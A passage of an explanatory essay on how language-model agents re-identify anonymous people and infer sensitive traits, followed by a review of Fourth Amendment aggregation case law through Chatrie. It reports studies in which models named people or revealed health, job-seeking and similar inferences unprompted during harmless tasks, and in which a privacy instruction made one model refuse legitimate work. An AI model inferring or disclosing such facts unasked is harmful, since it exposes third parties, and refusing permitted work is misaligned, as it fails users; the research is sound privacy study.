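Some statisticians and companies objected that nobody can be sure of a match in an incomplete file. Suppose an insurer publishes the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 customers without names, and an employer finds exactly one that fits an employee. The insurer can reply that the record may belong to somebody else with the same details. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye tested this defence in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (2019). They trained a statistical model on a small sample of a population to estimate p, the probability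 that a random person has a given combination of attributes. In a population of n people, the chance that nobody else has the same combination is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Of the records the model rated more than 95 per cent likely to be unique, about 7 per cent on average were not.

Rocher and colleagues applied the method to Sweeney's best-known case, in which a voter list led to the medical records of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts. A match on his ZIP code, sex and date of birth had a 77 per cent chance of being right. Including his number of children, five, would have raised the chance to 99.8 per cent. With fifteen demographic attributes, they found that 99.98 per cent of people in Massachusetts were unique. Commercial files can contain many more attributes, and they mention one that the data broker Experian sold as "de-identified", with 248 attributes for each of 120 million American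 households.

### What language models changed

All these methods needed data organized in columns. People also post millions of forum comments under invented usernames, and linking one of those accounts to its owner used to take a skilled investigator hours. That effort gave ordinary users a protection that lawyers call practical obscurity.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026) measured how much of that protection is left. (One co-author works at Anthropic; ETH Zurich directed the research.) Because nobody has a list of who is behind anonymous accounts, the researchers collected accounts whose owners had revealed their names and used a language model to strip out the names, links and other direct identifiers. They then tested whether an AI system could identify the owners.

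Two measures describe the results. *Recall* is the share of people the system correctly identifies, out of all those it could have identified. *Precision* is the share of its answers that are right. A system that answers only when its confidence is high has high precision and low recall.

In the first experiment, an AI agent with web access received descriptions of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. It named 226 of them (67 per cent) correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others, so 90 per cent of the names it gave were correct. It did less well on the discussion site Reddit, where it identified 13 of 25 academics and 9 of 36 people who had posted about their careers. Software engineers who discuss job hunting in general terms are hard to tell apart. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so an agency could run 10,000 accounts through such a system for at most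 $40,000.

The researchers also ran the agent on people who really had been promised some anonymity. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. The agent proposed names for 11 of the 33 who had discussed their past research. The researchers checked these by hand and judged nine correct, though they could not be certain.

Web search is hard to study because nobody outside the search company knows how it ranks results. For the main experiments, the researchers therefore gave the system two closed collections of profiles and asked which profiles in one belonged to people in the other. Language models summarised what each person's writing revealed about them, a similarity search produced a shortlist, and a stronger model chose the best candidate or none. A final step ranked the answers by confidence, which let the researchers measure how recall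 fell as they required higher precision.

For comparison, they adapted the Netflix method to the same data. The table gives recall when the system has to be right 99 per cent of the time.

| Test | Candidates | Language models | Adapted Netflix method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Match users of Reddit's main film forum to the same users in smaller film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
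| Match a Reddit user's older comments to newer ones, at least a year apart | 10,000 | about a third | close to 0% |

The abstract reports "up to 68% recall at 90% precision", against almost nothing for the best method without a language model. The 68 per cent is the best case, from the LinkedIn test with 1,000 candidates. With all 89,000 candidates, recall at the same precision was 55 per cent. Recall fell by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in candidates, and extending that trend to 100 million candidates gives 27 per cent, though the paper warns that such extrapolations are coarse. Recall was also higher for people who wrote more. In the film test, recall at 90 per cent precision was 3 per cent for users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48 per cent for those who had mentioned ten or more.

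The older method that scored near zero was designed for tables of ratings, and it was the only rival without a language model. The film test is the fairest comparison because both methods worked from the same extracted reviews, and there the language models did better by a much smaller margin. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) returned to the Netflix data with AI agents. With the least background information, the agents identified 79.2 per cent of people and a classical method identified 56.0 per cent. The advance is therefore largest for ordinary writing, which the older methods could barely use.

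Lermen and colleagues list several reasons why recall may be lower in practice than in their tests. People who link their forum account to LinkedIn probably care less about anonymity than people who don't. Two halves of one person's comment history resemble each other more than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps separate. The models may also have seen some of the posts in training, although they did better with more time to reason, which suggests that memorization was not the whole explanation. In most of the tests, every person had a match to find, which a real analyst could not assume. In a simulation where only one person in 10,000 had a match, recall at 90 per cent precision fell to about 9 per cent.

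They are more confident that the error rate would carry over, but even at 90 per cent precision, one name in ten is wrong. In a government file, each wrong name attaches a stranger's opinions and habits to a real person who does not know it.

### Follow-up studies and defences

In October, Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, addressed the lack of known correct answers. They took 822 people who had used their real names on a Reddit question-and-answer forum, gathered facts from web pages those people had linked to, and had a model write an invented interview with each of them without direct identifiers. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones. The researchers then asked fifteen configurations of AI models to name the interviewees. The best five each correctly named 47 to 48 per cent of them.

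Two of those five used models whose weights anyone can download, so an agency could run them on its own computers without agreeing to a company's ban on surveillance. Three of the models could name 15 to 28 per cent of the interviewees without searching the web, from what they had learned in training.

When Wen and Li tested all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. The invented interviews were about people with a public web page, whereas most people who take part in a study about their work have said much less about themselves online. The two figures are so compatible, and they suggest the danger is greatest for people with some public presence, such as organisers, academics and journalists.

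Removing names did little to prevent identification. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of transcripts that a model could identify, and at least one model still identified 85 per cent of the transcripts. Telling the models to respect privacy worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75 to 22 per cent. But in 37 per cent of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found it during its search.

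Other researchers have tried rewriting texts before release. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to find and mask revealing details. AI agents could then identify at most 7 of 53 people, but the text lost some of its usefulness. Simpler rewriting kept the text more useful but left a higher risk of identification. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) tests a similar defence for an author's writing style. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) points out that nearly all such methods protect each document separately, while an adversary combines everything an account has posted.

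Only whoever releases the text can apply these defences. They don't protect the woman near the naval base, whose phone location data a broker already holds, or anyone whose old posts an agency has already copied.

### When is information "identifiable"?

The research suggests that whether a file identifies people depends on what other data the analyst has and how good the analyst's tools are. A month of phone location records might be anonymous to an office with no other data but identifiable to one that can compare overnight locations with property records.

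On a narrow reading, "personal or identifiable information" in OpenAI's clause covers only data that contains a name, number or address. Anyone can check whether a file meets that test by looking at it. But this reading leaves out location trails and posts under a username, even when a model can easily name the people behind them. As models improve, they will be able to identify people from more of the data that the ban leaves out.

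On the broad reading, which covers any record an analyst could link to a person, the ban grows as AI models improve. A file of forum posts that nobody could in practice have linked to their authors in 2020 would fall under it in 2026, although neither the file nor the contract had changed. The department could fairly object that it cannot plan around the word "identifiable" if its meaning shifts with each new model, and that the word excludes almost nothing if it covers almost every record about an individual. The objection is weaker than it looks because the clause forbids only deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, so the department could still use payroll files and supplier lists as before, even if they all counted as identifiable.

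OpenAI could also argue that the definition matters less than it seems. The published sentence prohibits tracking Americans, "including" through the use of such information, so it would forbid tracking them through other data too. But a customer that considers its trails anonymous will probably deny that it is tracking U.S. persons, since it doesn't know whose trails they are.

The phrase is also hard to combine with a requirement of intent, because an office often cannot tell whether a file is identifiable until it runs a model over it, and by then the model may have produced the names. The office can say it believed the seller's claim that the data was anonymous. Under the Model Penal Code's high-probability test, an office that knew four points single out most phone users would have trouble claiming it was unaware that the data was identifiable. But it could reply that it knew only that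 the trails were unique, and did not expect the model to identify the people who left them.

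## What can a model infer about people when nobody asks it to?

The naval office could say that it never expected a model to name the owners of its phone trails. How believable that is depends on how often models identify people without being asked. Ko and colleagues measured this, and their results bear on the critics' second premise, that an agency can learn what it would have learned through surveillance without anyone having a provable intent to surveil.

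They tested for what they call *inference-driven linkage*, in which a model names a specific person by combining details that would not identify anyone on their own. The tests used data that companies had released years earlier, an artificial benchmark, and records of people talking to AI systems.

The old data included the Netflix ratings. With only two of a subscriber's ratings, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 79.2 per cent, against 56.0 per cent for the classical matching method. This comparison slightly favours the agents, because Anthropic's Claude 4.5 scored only 53.3 per cent and its results varied widely between samples. The researchers had also shifted the dates of the ratings by up to three weeks, and the classical method scored 60.2 per cent when it allowed for errors that large instead of up to 14 days. With four or more ratings, every method scored over 90 per cent. The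 agents' main advantage is that they worked from plain-language instructions, while the classical method needed an expert to design its scoring rules.

The researchers also gave an agent with web access 40 search histories from the logs that AOL released in 2006. It named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public records. They had picked histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests, so the result doesn't show how often the agent could identify ordinary users. In the third setting, agents named six scientists from Anthropic's redacted interviews and one person from 30 masked ChatGPT conversations. In all these tests, the agent's task was to identify somebody. The benchmark, *InferLink*, varied the task.

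### The same files with a different request

Each InferLink test has two tables of ten people each, one with identified customers or staff and one anonymous. Exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five kinds of fact about each person. Three are broad, such as the type of product bought, and two are rare enough to single someone out, such as an unusual number of refunds. In the scenario, the analyst has an authorised reason to hold both tables and needs both for the job, much like an office working with lawfully acquired data.

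The researchers kept the tables the same and changed only the request. In the harmless version, an analyst might ask whether customers who write more reviews also spend more over time. The second version asks the model to find any customer who appears in both tables, and the third gives a customer number and asks for that person's anonymous record. The researchers counted a link if the model correctly identified the shared person at any point in the conversation. They then repeated the tests with an added instruction to offer group statistics instead of matching people across the tables.

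The table gives the share of tests in which each model made the link, first without the privacy instruction and then with it. Each figure is an average over 60 tests.

| Request | o4-mini (OpenAI) | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Claude 4.5 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless analysis | 40% → 5% | 13% → 0% | 77% → 7% |
| Find anyone who appears in both tables | 48% → 7% | 85% → 0% | 92% → 7% |
| Find a particular customer | 72% → 20% | 85% → 2% | 98% → 3% |

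Without the instruction, GPT-5's behaviour depended heavily on what the user wanted, while Claude 4.5's hardly did. Claude gave an identity in about three out of four tests even when the user had no interest in identifying anybody. Under harmless wording, GPT-5 gave an identity most often when the clues were places and times, in 5 of 20 tests. The naval office's file contains the same kind of data.

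Most of the linking in the harmless tests was unnecessary to finish the task, although comparing reviews with spending seems to require joining the two tables person by person. With the privacy instruction, Claude linked people in only 7 per cent of these tests and still completed 92 per cent of the tasks, against 97 per cent without it. The researchers did not grade the quality of the work, however. Ten-row tables with one guaranteed match are also far easier to link than a real file full of near-duplicates, so the rates can't predict how often an agency's model would name somebody.

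The instruction interfered more with the work when the user did want to find someone. Claude's completion rate for requests about a particular customer fell from 99 to 45 per cent because it also refused legitimate parts of the work, while GPT-5's fell only from 87 to 82 per cent. An investigator with a lawful reason to look for a particular person would have good reason to remove the instruction, but doing so would also remove its protection for everyone else in the files.

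No model refused a harmless request. GPT-5 refused most often, in a quarter of tests, when the user specified a person and the clues were places and times. Ko and colleagues suspect that this combination resembles surveillance, which safety training discourages. If they are right, the training works somewhat like an intent-based ban, because it responds to whether a request looks like surveillance and does little to limit what the answer contains.

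### Facts that people never stated

A model can also use other data to infer unstated facts, such as health or politics, about a person whose name the analyst already has. This is called *attribute inference*. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero et al., 2023) gives the example of a forum user who complains about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, inferred that the user lived in Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

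The researchers collected 520 public Reddit profiles and spent about 112 hours labelling them by hand for eight attributes. They then compared nine models' guesses with the labels. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5 per cent of the time, and one of its first three was right 95.2 per cent of the time. Its accuracy varied by attribute:

| Attribute | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
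| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Current location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

The researchers estimated that the model cost a hundredth as much as human labellers and took a 240th of the time. But they chose forums where people tend to reveal personal details, and scored only the labels they were at least fairly certain about. The results therefore show how closely GPT-4 matched a careful reader when there were clues to find, not how many Reddit users have an income a model could deduce.

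Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial tool that removed places, ages, organisations and similar details. GPT-4 still gave the right location about 55 per cent of the time, because dialect and local habits remained in the text. OpenAI's and Meta's models refused none of the profiling requests, while Anthropic's refused 2.8 per cent and Google's 10.7 per cent.

Researchers have since found similar results with pictures. In *VeilLens* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 40.2 per cent of a set of photos within half a kilometre of where they were taken. That fell to 14.6 per cent after a tool edited out revealing details. *MultiPriv* (2025), which covers more than 50 models that can read images, attributes the risk mainly to reasoning rather than to recognising what is in a picture. If so, the risk will grow as models reason better, even if their image recognition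 does not improve. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) describes inferring a person's health and psychological traits from a collection of their photos.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built full profiles of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. Given only a name and an employer, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro found about 96 facts per person, 93 per cent of them correct, at a cost the researchers put at under $3. Human experts took about 18 minutes per person and found 15 facts, all correct. The agent would find less about most people, because scientists leave unusually rich public records. These requests resemble case A, in which an analyst asks for a profile of a named American, but the agent chose which parts of the person's life to look into.

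Chen and colleagues also surveyed 60 people, who rated conclusions that an agent had pieced together from several sources as more invasive than facts it had inferred from one. They disagreed widely about whether investigating public information invades privacy. They objected mostly to what the agent produced, and an intent-based ban does not depend on that.

Telling a model to leave out sensitive facts solves only part of the problem. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had AI assistants write routine messages, such as hotel bookings, for invented users whose records pointed to a health condition, a religion or money trouble. A second model tried to guess that fact from the message alone. To allow for lucky guesses, the researchers subtracted the rate at which it guessed the same fact when the records contained no trace of it.

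When told not to overshare, recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stated the secret outright in under 1 per cent of cases. Yet the second model could still find it in 16 to 25 per cent of cases when given three guesses at each of five drafts. One typical clue was a request for a fridge for temperature-sensitive medicine. A summary of a foreign target's messages could reveal an American's illness in the same way, even if its author had avoided naming it.

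### Safe answers that are not safe together

Some inferences can be drawn only by combining records. Suppose a union meeting and a phone were each in one of two buildings, with all four combinations equally likely. Knowing only the meeting's location or only the phone's gives no information about whether the phone was at the meeting, but knowing both settles the question. A rule that checked each record separately would allow both.

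*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) makes the point more generally for AI agents that work in a chain. Even if a designer caps how many bits each agent's output carries about that agent's sensitive data, the chain's final output may still reveal much more than any cap suggests.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested a hostile questioner who collects harmless answers from several agents. In their example, one agent matches customer numbers to names, another to purchases and a third to insurance claims. The questioner learns that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and infers that he is probably worried about his heart.

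Across 119 scenarios, GPT-5 blocked about 70 per cent of the sensitive combinations when it used ordinary step-by-step reasoning, while two weaker models blocked only about a third. When the agents tried to work out what the questioner was after, all three models blocked 89 to 97 per cent, but this lowered the two weaker models' success on harmless questions by 12 or 13 percentage points. When the agents instead shared what they had been asked and any one of them could veto an answer, they blocked slightly fewer sensitive combinations but succeeded on more of the harmless questions.

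A defence that looks for a hostile aim will miss privacy leaks that happen when the user has none. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies such leaks. In one example, an employee asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report. The assistant reads a restaurant charge, a calendar entry for the same lunch, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a search about whether non-compete clauses are valid. It then mentions in the report, which goes to the employee's manager, that the employee may be looking for another job.

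Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 tests in which several sources together supported a sensitive conclusion that the task did not need. Six models completed 98.0 per cent of the tasks on average and stated the sensitive conclusion in 88.6 per cent of them. The rate rose from 78.7 per cent when the conclusion needed two sources to 93.4 per cent when it needed five. Every test contained such a conclusion by design, so the 88.6 per cent average does not estimate how often models do this in real offices.

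Written instructions helped much less here than in InferLink. They worked best on models that reasoned before answering, where an instruction to report only what the task required cut the rate of unrequested inference from 81.4 to 69.8 per cent and task completion from 97.9 to 94.2 per cent. Extra training on one model reduced its inference rate from 78.4 to 64.8 per cent on a separate set of tests and lowered completion by about one point. In 11 per cent of the reasoning models' outputs, the inference appeared in the recorded reasoning but not in the answer. An office that stores its agents' reasoning would therefore keep inferences that no analyst had seen.

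Protecting privacy does not always make a model less useful. Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026), in *MosaicLeaks*, studied agents that search the web while working with a company's private documents. An observer who saw only the searches could often piece together private facts. Training a small model on both accuracy and privacy reduced such leaks from 34.0 to 6.5 per cent of tasks and raised its accuracy from 48.7 to 58.1 per cent. Training for accuracy alone made the leaks worse. These leaks came from search terms rather than profiles, but the result suggests that developers can reduce the problem. Few defences exist so far. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, surveyed privacy in AI agents and found that inferences from combined records and from separate sessions were the two risks with the least protection.

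### What if most of the matches are wrong?

One reason to doubt that unrequested profiling matters is that models make mistakes, especially when they look for something rare. Suppose a file covers 10 million people, 1,000 of whom have some trait, such as secretly helping a foreign intelligence service. A model that catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else will flag 950 people who have the trait and 99,990 who don't, so over 99 per cent of the people it flags don't have the trait.

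If a share *p* of people have the trait, and the model flags a share *s* of those who have it and a share *f* of those who don't, the share of flagged people who have it is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is tiny, most flagged people don't have the trait unless *f* is tiny too. For half the people it flags to have this trait, the model could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 of the people without it.

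The same model does far better with a common trait, say support for a political movement that one person in five favours:

| | Rare trait (1,000 people) | Common trait (2 million people) |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged correctly | 950 | 1,900,000 |
| People flagged wrongly | 99,990 | 80,000 |
| Share of flagged people who have the trait | 0.9% | 96% |

Model errors are therefore a good argument against using AI to hunt for spies, but hardly an argument against using it to sort people by religion or politics, which is much closer to what people fear from mass surveillance.

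The hunt for spies can still do harm when most of the people flagged are innocent. An agency would not treat all 100,940 flagged people as guilty, but it might take a second look at them. If it ran another test of the same quality, with errors unrelated to the first, about 900 spies and 1,000 innocent people would remain, so nearly half the people on the list would be spies. But the agency would have examined almost 100,000 innocent people more closely to produce that list. In practice, two tests on similar data would tend to make the same mistakes, so more innocent people would stay on the list. The agency could instead accept only the model's most confident answers, but it would miss most of the spies, just as Lermen and colleagues' system missed most of the people it was looking for when real matches were rare.

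Mistakes also do harm that accurate surveillance would not. Chen and colleagues measured 79 per cent accuracy for an agent running on GPT-4.1, which produced about 101 statements per person, so each profile would contain about 21 false ones. The person usually can't see the file to correct it. If an analyst had followed the woman near the naval base in person, the office would at least know that she was the one at the clinic.

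### Somebody chose to run the system

A defender of the ban can reply that somebody bought the data, wrote the task, chose the model and gave it access to the files, so a court can look for intent higher up than the analyst who got an unexpected answer. The Model Penal Code gives this reply some support, since it treats both a person's goal and the means they choose as intended.

The reply is strongest in case D, where processing everybody's phone trail is part of the method the office chose. If the analyst knows that the model tells residents from strangers by working out where each phone is overnight, then finding people's homes is part of the chosen method too. But if the analyst only asks for unusual phones and leaves the method to the model, it is hard to say that anyone chose to locate homes. The more an agent chooses its own method, the less of that method a human can have intended.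 Even if there was intent, that doesn't settle whether sorting nameless trails counts as "tracking".

In case E, where an agent tidying a supplier database names a private person, whoever gave it the files intended it to tidy them and was at most aware that it might do something else as well. If a model named somebody in 13 per cent of harmless tasks, as GPT-5 did in the InferLink figures, and each run were independent, the chance of 50 runs without a name would be about one in a thousand. An office that knew the rate could be practically certain that its agents would identify somebody, without knowing who or when. Judge Bates faced the same problem in 2011, and the NSA avoided a breach on that point because of a phrase that OpenAI's published clause lacks. The office's state of mind could therefore put it in breach if "intentionally" includes knowledge, but not if it requires purpose.

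An office's choice of model would rarely prove that it intended surveillance. Suppose it chose Claude 4.5, which linked people in 77 per cent of harmless tests, over GPT-5, which did so in 13 per cent. Claude 4.5 also completed 97 per cent of those tasks, against GPT-5's 87 per cent, so although the choice looks suspicious, the office could truthfully say that it wanted the better tool.

The choice of precautions would matter more under a rule against recklessness. It is hard to justify leaving out a short instruction that cuts linking from 77 to 7 per cent and lowers task completion by five points. But where instructions barely work, as in the tests by Qiao and colleagues, an office could add them, get the profiles anyway and cite the instructions as proof of good intentions.

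Once the unrequested name appears, the analyst has to decide whether to delete it, file it or search for more about the person. A further search would be case A, which the ban most clearly covers. But by then the office already has the first profile, which can be produced without anyone intending it.

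## Does the Fourth Amendment treat aggregation as a search?

The critics' third premise is that the law does not stop agencies from combining records into profiles. The Fourth Amendment is the obvious place to check that premise, because OpenAI's contract requires intelligence work on private information to comply with it, regardless of the user's intent.

The Fourth Amendment limits only conduct that counts as a search or a seizure. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which FBI agents recorded a man's calls from a public phone booth, courts have generally found a search when the government intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Looking at something in plain public view is not a search, but under the *mosaic theory*, many such observations can together amount to one. In the latest major decision, *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court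 found that government access to only two hours of phone location data was a search, and lawyers disagree about whether the theory still matters after that ruling.

### An argument the CIA used first

The theory began as the government's argument for keeping secrets. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), a lawyer and a doctor used the Freedom of Information Act to ask who had carried out MKULTRA, a secret CIA research programme on controlling human behaviour. The Supreme Court let the agency withhold the researchers' names. It also let the agency withhold their universities' names, because a well-informed observer could use those to identify the researchers. The Court accepted that a foreign intelligence service can piece together a secret from details that look trivial on their own.

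Four years later the Court protected a private person on similar grounds. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), journalists asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI had compiled its file from police and court records across the country, many of them public. The Court held that the FBI could refuse, because a single summary exposes a person far more than papers scattered among courthouses that hardly anyone would visit. The decision made "practical obscurity" a legal term. However, the justices were interpreting a statute and said the constitutional question was different.

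### Following a car

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police hid a radio beeper in a drum of chloroform to help them follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search because anyone on the road could have watched the car. The defendant warned that this reasoning would permit round-the-clock surveillance of any citizen, and the Court replied that "different constitutional principles" might apply if that ever happened. A year later, in *United States v. Karo*, the Court held that using a beeper to learn what is inside a home is a search.

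*United States v. Maynard* (2010) tested the warning in *Knotts*. Agents investigating Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner, attached a GPS tracker to the Jeep he drove and recorded its movements for 28 days. They had obtained a warrant but missed its deadline. The D.C. Circuit held that the tracking was a search, for two reasons. A stranger might see any one of Jones's trips, but almost certainly would not see all of them. The whole month also revealed things that no single trip did. A woman's visit to a gynaecologist reveals little, but it means something different if she visits a baby shop a few weeks later. A later ruling, reproduced on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes *Maynard* as saying that long surveillance shows what a person "does repeatedly, what he does not do, and what he does ensemble". The *Maynard* judges cited *Sims* for this argument, which the government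 had often made itself.

The Supreme Court upheld the result in *United States v. Jones* (2012) for a narrower reason. Five justices held that agents had searched the Jeep by physically attaching a device to it. Five justices, including one from that majority, also thought that long-term tracking would be a search even without a trespass. Samuel Alito, writing for four of them, reasoned that following a car for weeks used to take so many officers that people could reasonably expect police not to do it. He did not say when tracking becomes a search, only that four weeks was surely too long. Sonia Sotomayor thought that even short-term monitoring could reveal a person's politics, religion and sex life, and that courts should consider whether people expect the government to record and aggregate their movements.

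### Phone records and the third-party doctrine

Under the *third-party doctrine*, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a business, such as a bank or phone company. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to cheques and deposit slips in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled phone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). In both cases, it reasoned that the customer had shared the information voluntarily and taken the risk that the company would pass it on.

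*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. While investigating a series of shop robberies, the FBI obtained records of which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. One company handed over 127 days of records, and a judge ordered another to produce seven days. The records showed his location about 101 times a day on average, to within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The Court held, five to four, that obtaining the records was a search.

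Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the *Jones* concurrences to find that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in "the whole of" their physical movements. He considered phone location records more intrusive than a GPS tracker because people carry phones into homes and doctors' offices, and because police could look back at the movements of anyone, including people they had not suspected at the time. He distinguished *Miller* and *Smith* because location records reveal far more than deposit slips, and because people don't really choose to share them when it is hard to live a modern life without a phone. The Court held that obtaining seven days of records was a search and did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period would be.

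### Planes over Baltimore

In 2020 Baltimore's police hired a company to photograph the city from planes. The planes photographed about 90 per cent of the city once per second for up to twelve hours a day, and the company normally kept the images for 45 days. Each person appeared as a dot, and analysts could follow the dots backwards and forwards in time from the scene of a crime. Community activists sued, in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021).

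The city argued that the dots were anonymous and that analysts lost track of people every night. The Fourth Circuit rejected this by eight votes to seven, reasoning that police could fill the gaps with street cameras and licence plate readers, and that people's movements are so habitual that a few points usually identify them. De Montjoye and colleagues had found much the same in phone records. The court held that accessing the images was a search because it let police make deductions from people's movements as a whole. It did not need to decide whether taking the photographs was also a search. The decision is very helpful to anyone worried about aggregation because it found a search even though the police's own contractor already had the data.

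### Which observations should a court add up?

The theory's best-known critic is the Stanford law professor Orin Kerr, who examined it at length in a 2012 article. In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, Kerr (2026) urged the Supreme Court to reject it altogether, arguing that courts cannot apply it consistently.

To treat aggregation as a search, courts would have to decide how long the surveillance must last. If obtaining a week of records is a search, police could request six days and 23 hours, then make another request. Courts would also have to decide which methods count, since 28 days of tracking by GPS, by a camera on a pole or by officers in cars might reveal the same things. Finally, they would have to decide which observations to group together. An agency might use phone records one day and a camera the next, or federal and state investigators might each collect half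 of the total.

Kerr's deepest objection is that the invasiveness of a new fact "always depends on what else we know". A record of one visit to a clinic reveals more to an office that already holds a year of the same phone's movements. A judge would therefore have to know everything the office already held before deciding whether the next record completed a mosaic. AI makes this harder, because a model can find connections in old files that nobody had noticed.

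Defenders of the mosaic theory have reasonable answers to some of these objections. Judges already apply vague standards, such as probable cause, and if courts treated each observation separately, the government could follow everyone indefinitely without ever conducting a search. *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, a note in the Texas Law Review, argues that *Carpenter* made the theory easier to apply by letting courts draw lines based on the *type* of data instead of the amount, and found that many lower courts had done so.

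Sorting data by type works for phone location, which is revealing in itself. It helps much less with the expense report that Qiao and colleagues described, where a restaurant charge, a calendar entry and a contact card together suggested that an employee was looking for another job, because none of those records is of an especially sensitive type. The approach that best answers Kerr therefore leaves out some of the cases that first made aggregation a concern.

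### Chatrie and the two-hour question

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union near Richmond, Virginia, and escaped with $195,000. Camera footage appeared to show him talking on a phone beforehand. Police had no suspect, so they got a *geofence warrant*, which orders a company to report which phones were inside a given area at a given time. Google's Location History feature recorded a phone's position every two minutes or so, to within about 20 metres.

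Google first gave police data without names on 19 phones that had been within 150 metres of the credit union in the hour around the robbery. Police chose nine, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including those beyond the 150 metres. Police then chose three, and Google gave them the owners' names, including Okello Chatrie's.

On 29 June 2026 the Court held, by six votes to three, that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices. The government mainly argued that two hours of movements reveal little about a person's life. Kagan answered that even a single trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a defence lawyer can be private. She added that police could choose an event first, such as a gun show or a political rally, and then see who had been there. The analyst in case B does this by asking who attended a rally in Ohio.

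Her broader answer was that Fourth Amendment protection has never depended on whether an intrusion "goes too far", a test that courts use for regulations that reduce the value of property. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. In *Katz* the police had just 18 minutes of recordings, and the Court still found a search. A short time window did not reassure the majority either, because officials could choose it with hindsight from a database of everyone's movements.

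The government conceded that following someone into a private home for even two hours would probably be a search, but pointed out that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan replied that whether something is a search does not depend on what the police find. Quoting an older case, she wrote that a search is "good or bad when it starts".

The majority also refused to apply the third-party doctrine, although Location History was optional. Google had repeatedly prompted users to turn it on and had warned some that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Nearly everything people do on a smartphone involves opting in, so a rule based on each opt-in would leave emails and photographs exposed too. Kagan concluded that people don't give up their privacy by doing ordinary things on their phones.

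The Court did not decide whether the search was *reasonable*. It sent that question back to the appeals court, which must consider each of the three steps. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have held the last two steps invalid because the warrant let officers choose whom to investigate further. She noted that police had first asked for more data on all 19 phones and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

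Neil Gorsuch, the sixth vote, would abandon the *Katz* test. He thought that Location History was Chatrie's property, like a diary left with someone else for safekeeping, and that the government had searched it.

Alito wrote the main dissent. He argued that the case would not affect Chatrie's conviction, since the police had relied on a warrant in good faith, and that Google had since stopped storing the data in a way that lets it answer such warrants. On the merits, he saw no difference between Google's records and the bank records in *Miller*, because Chatrie had agreed to let a business keep and use the information. Alito would also have kept the limits in *Carpenter*, because two hours around a credit union cover only a small part of a person's movements. Clarence Thomas joined the part of the dissent about whether to hear the case, and Amy Coney Barrett joined parts of the rest. Barrett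 added that she accepted *Carpenter* but thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements.

The dissent's hardest question for the majority is why phone locations are protected when card payments, which can show the same clinic visits, are not. Alito doubted that this distinction would last and asked about Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments. An AI model would combine records like these, and the majority did not say how to classify them.

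### Did Chatrie end the mosaic theory?

The law firm Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* suggests that the decision "may spell the practical end" of the theory. Courts used to struggle over how many days of tracking were too many, but the firm reasons that they hardly need to count if two hours is already a search. Kagan used one of Kerr's objections, that a grace period would raise endless questions about when the clock restarts, but she rejected his view that Chatrie had lost his protection by opting in. Kerr, in *Stanford's Orin Kerr on Court's Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, called the opinion surprising and expansive, while Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* considers it "narrow and incremental".

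Stevens & Lee seem to be right about phone location data. But the theory still matters where a single observation is unrestricted, as in litigation over licence plate readers, the roadside cameras that record passing cars. The company Flock runs a network of more than 120,000 of them. A police officer may read one number plate without any justification, so drivers can object only to the accumulation of readings.

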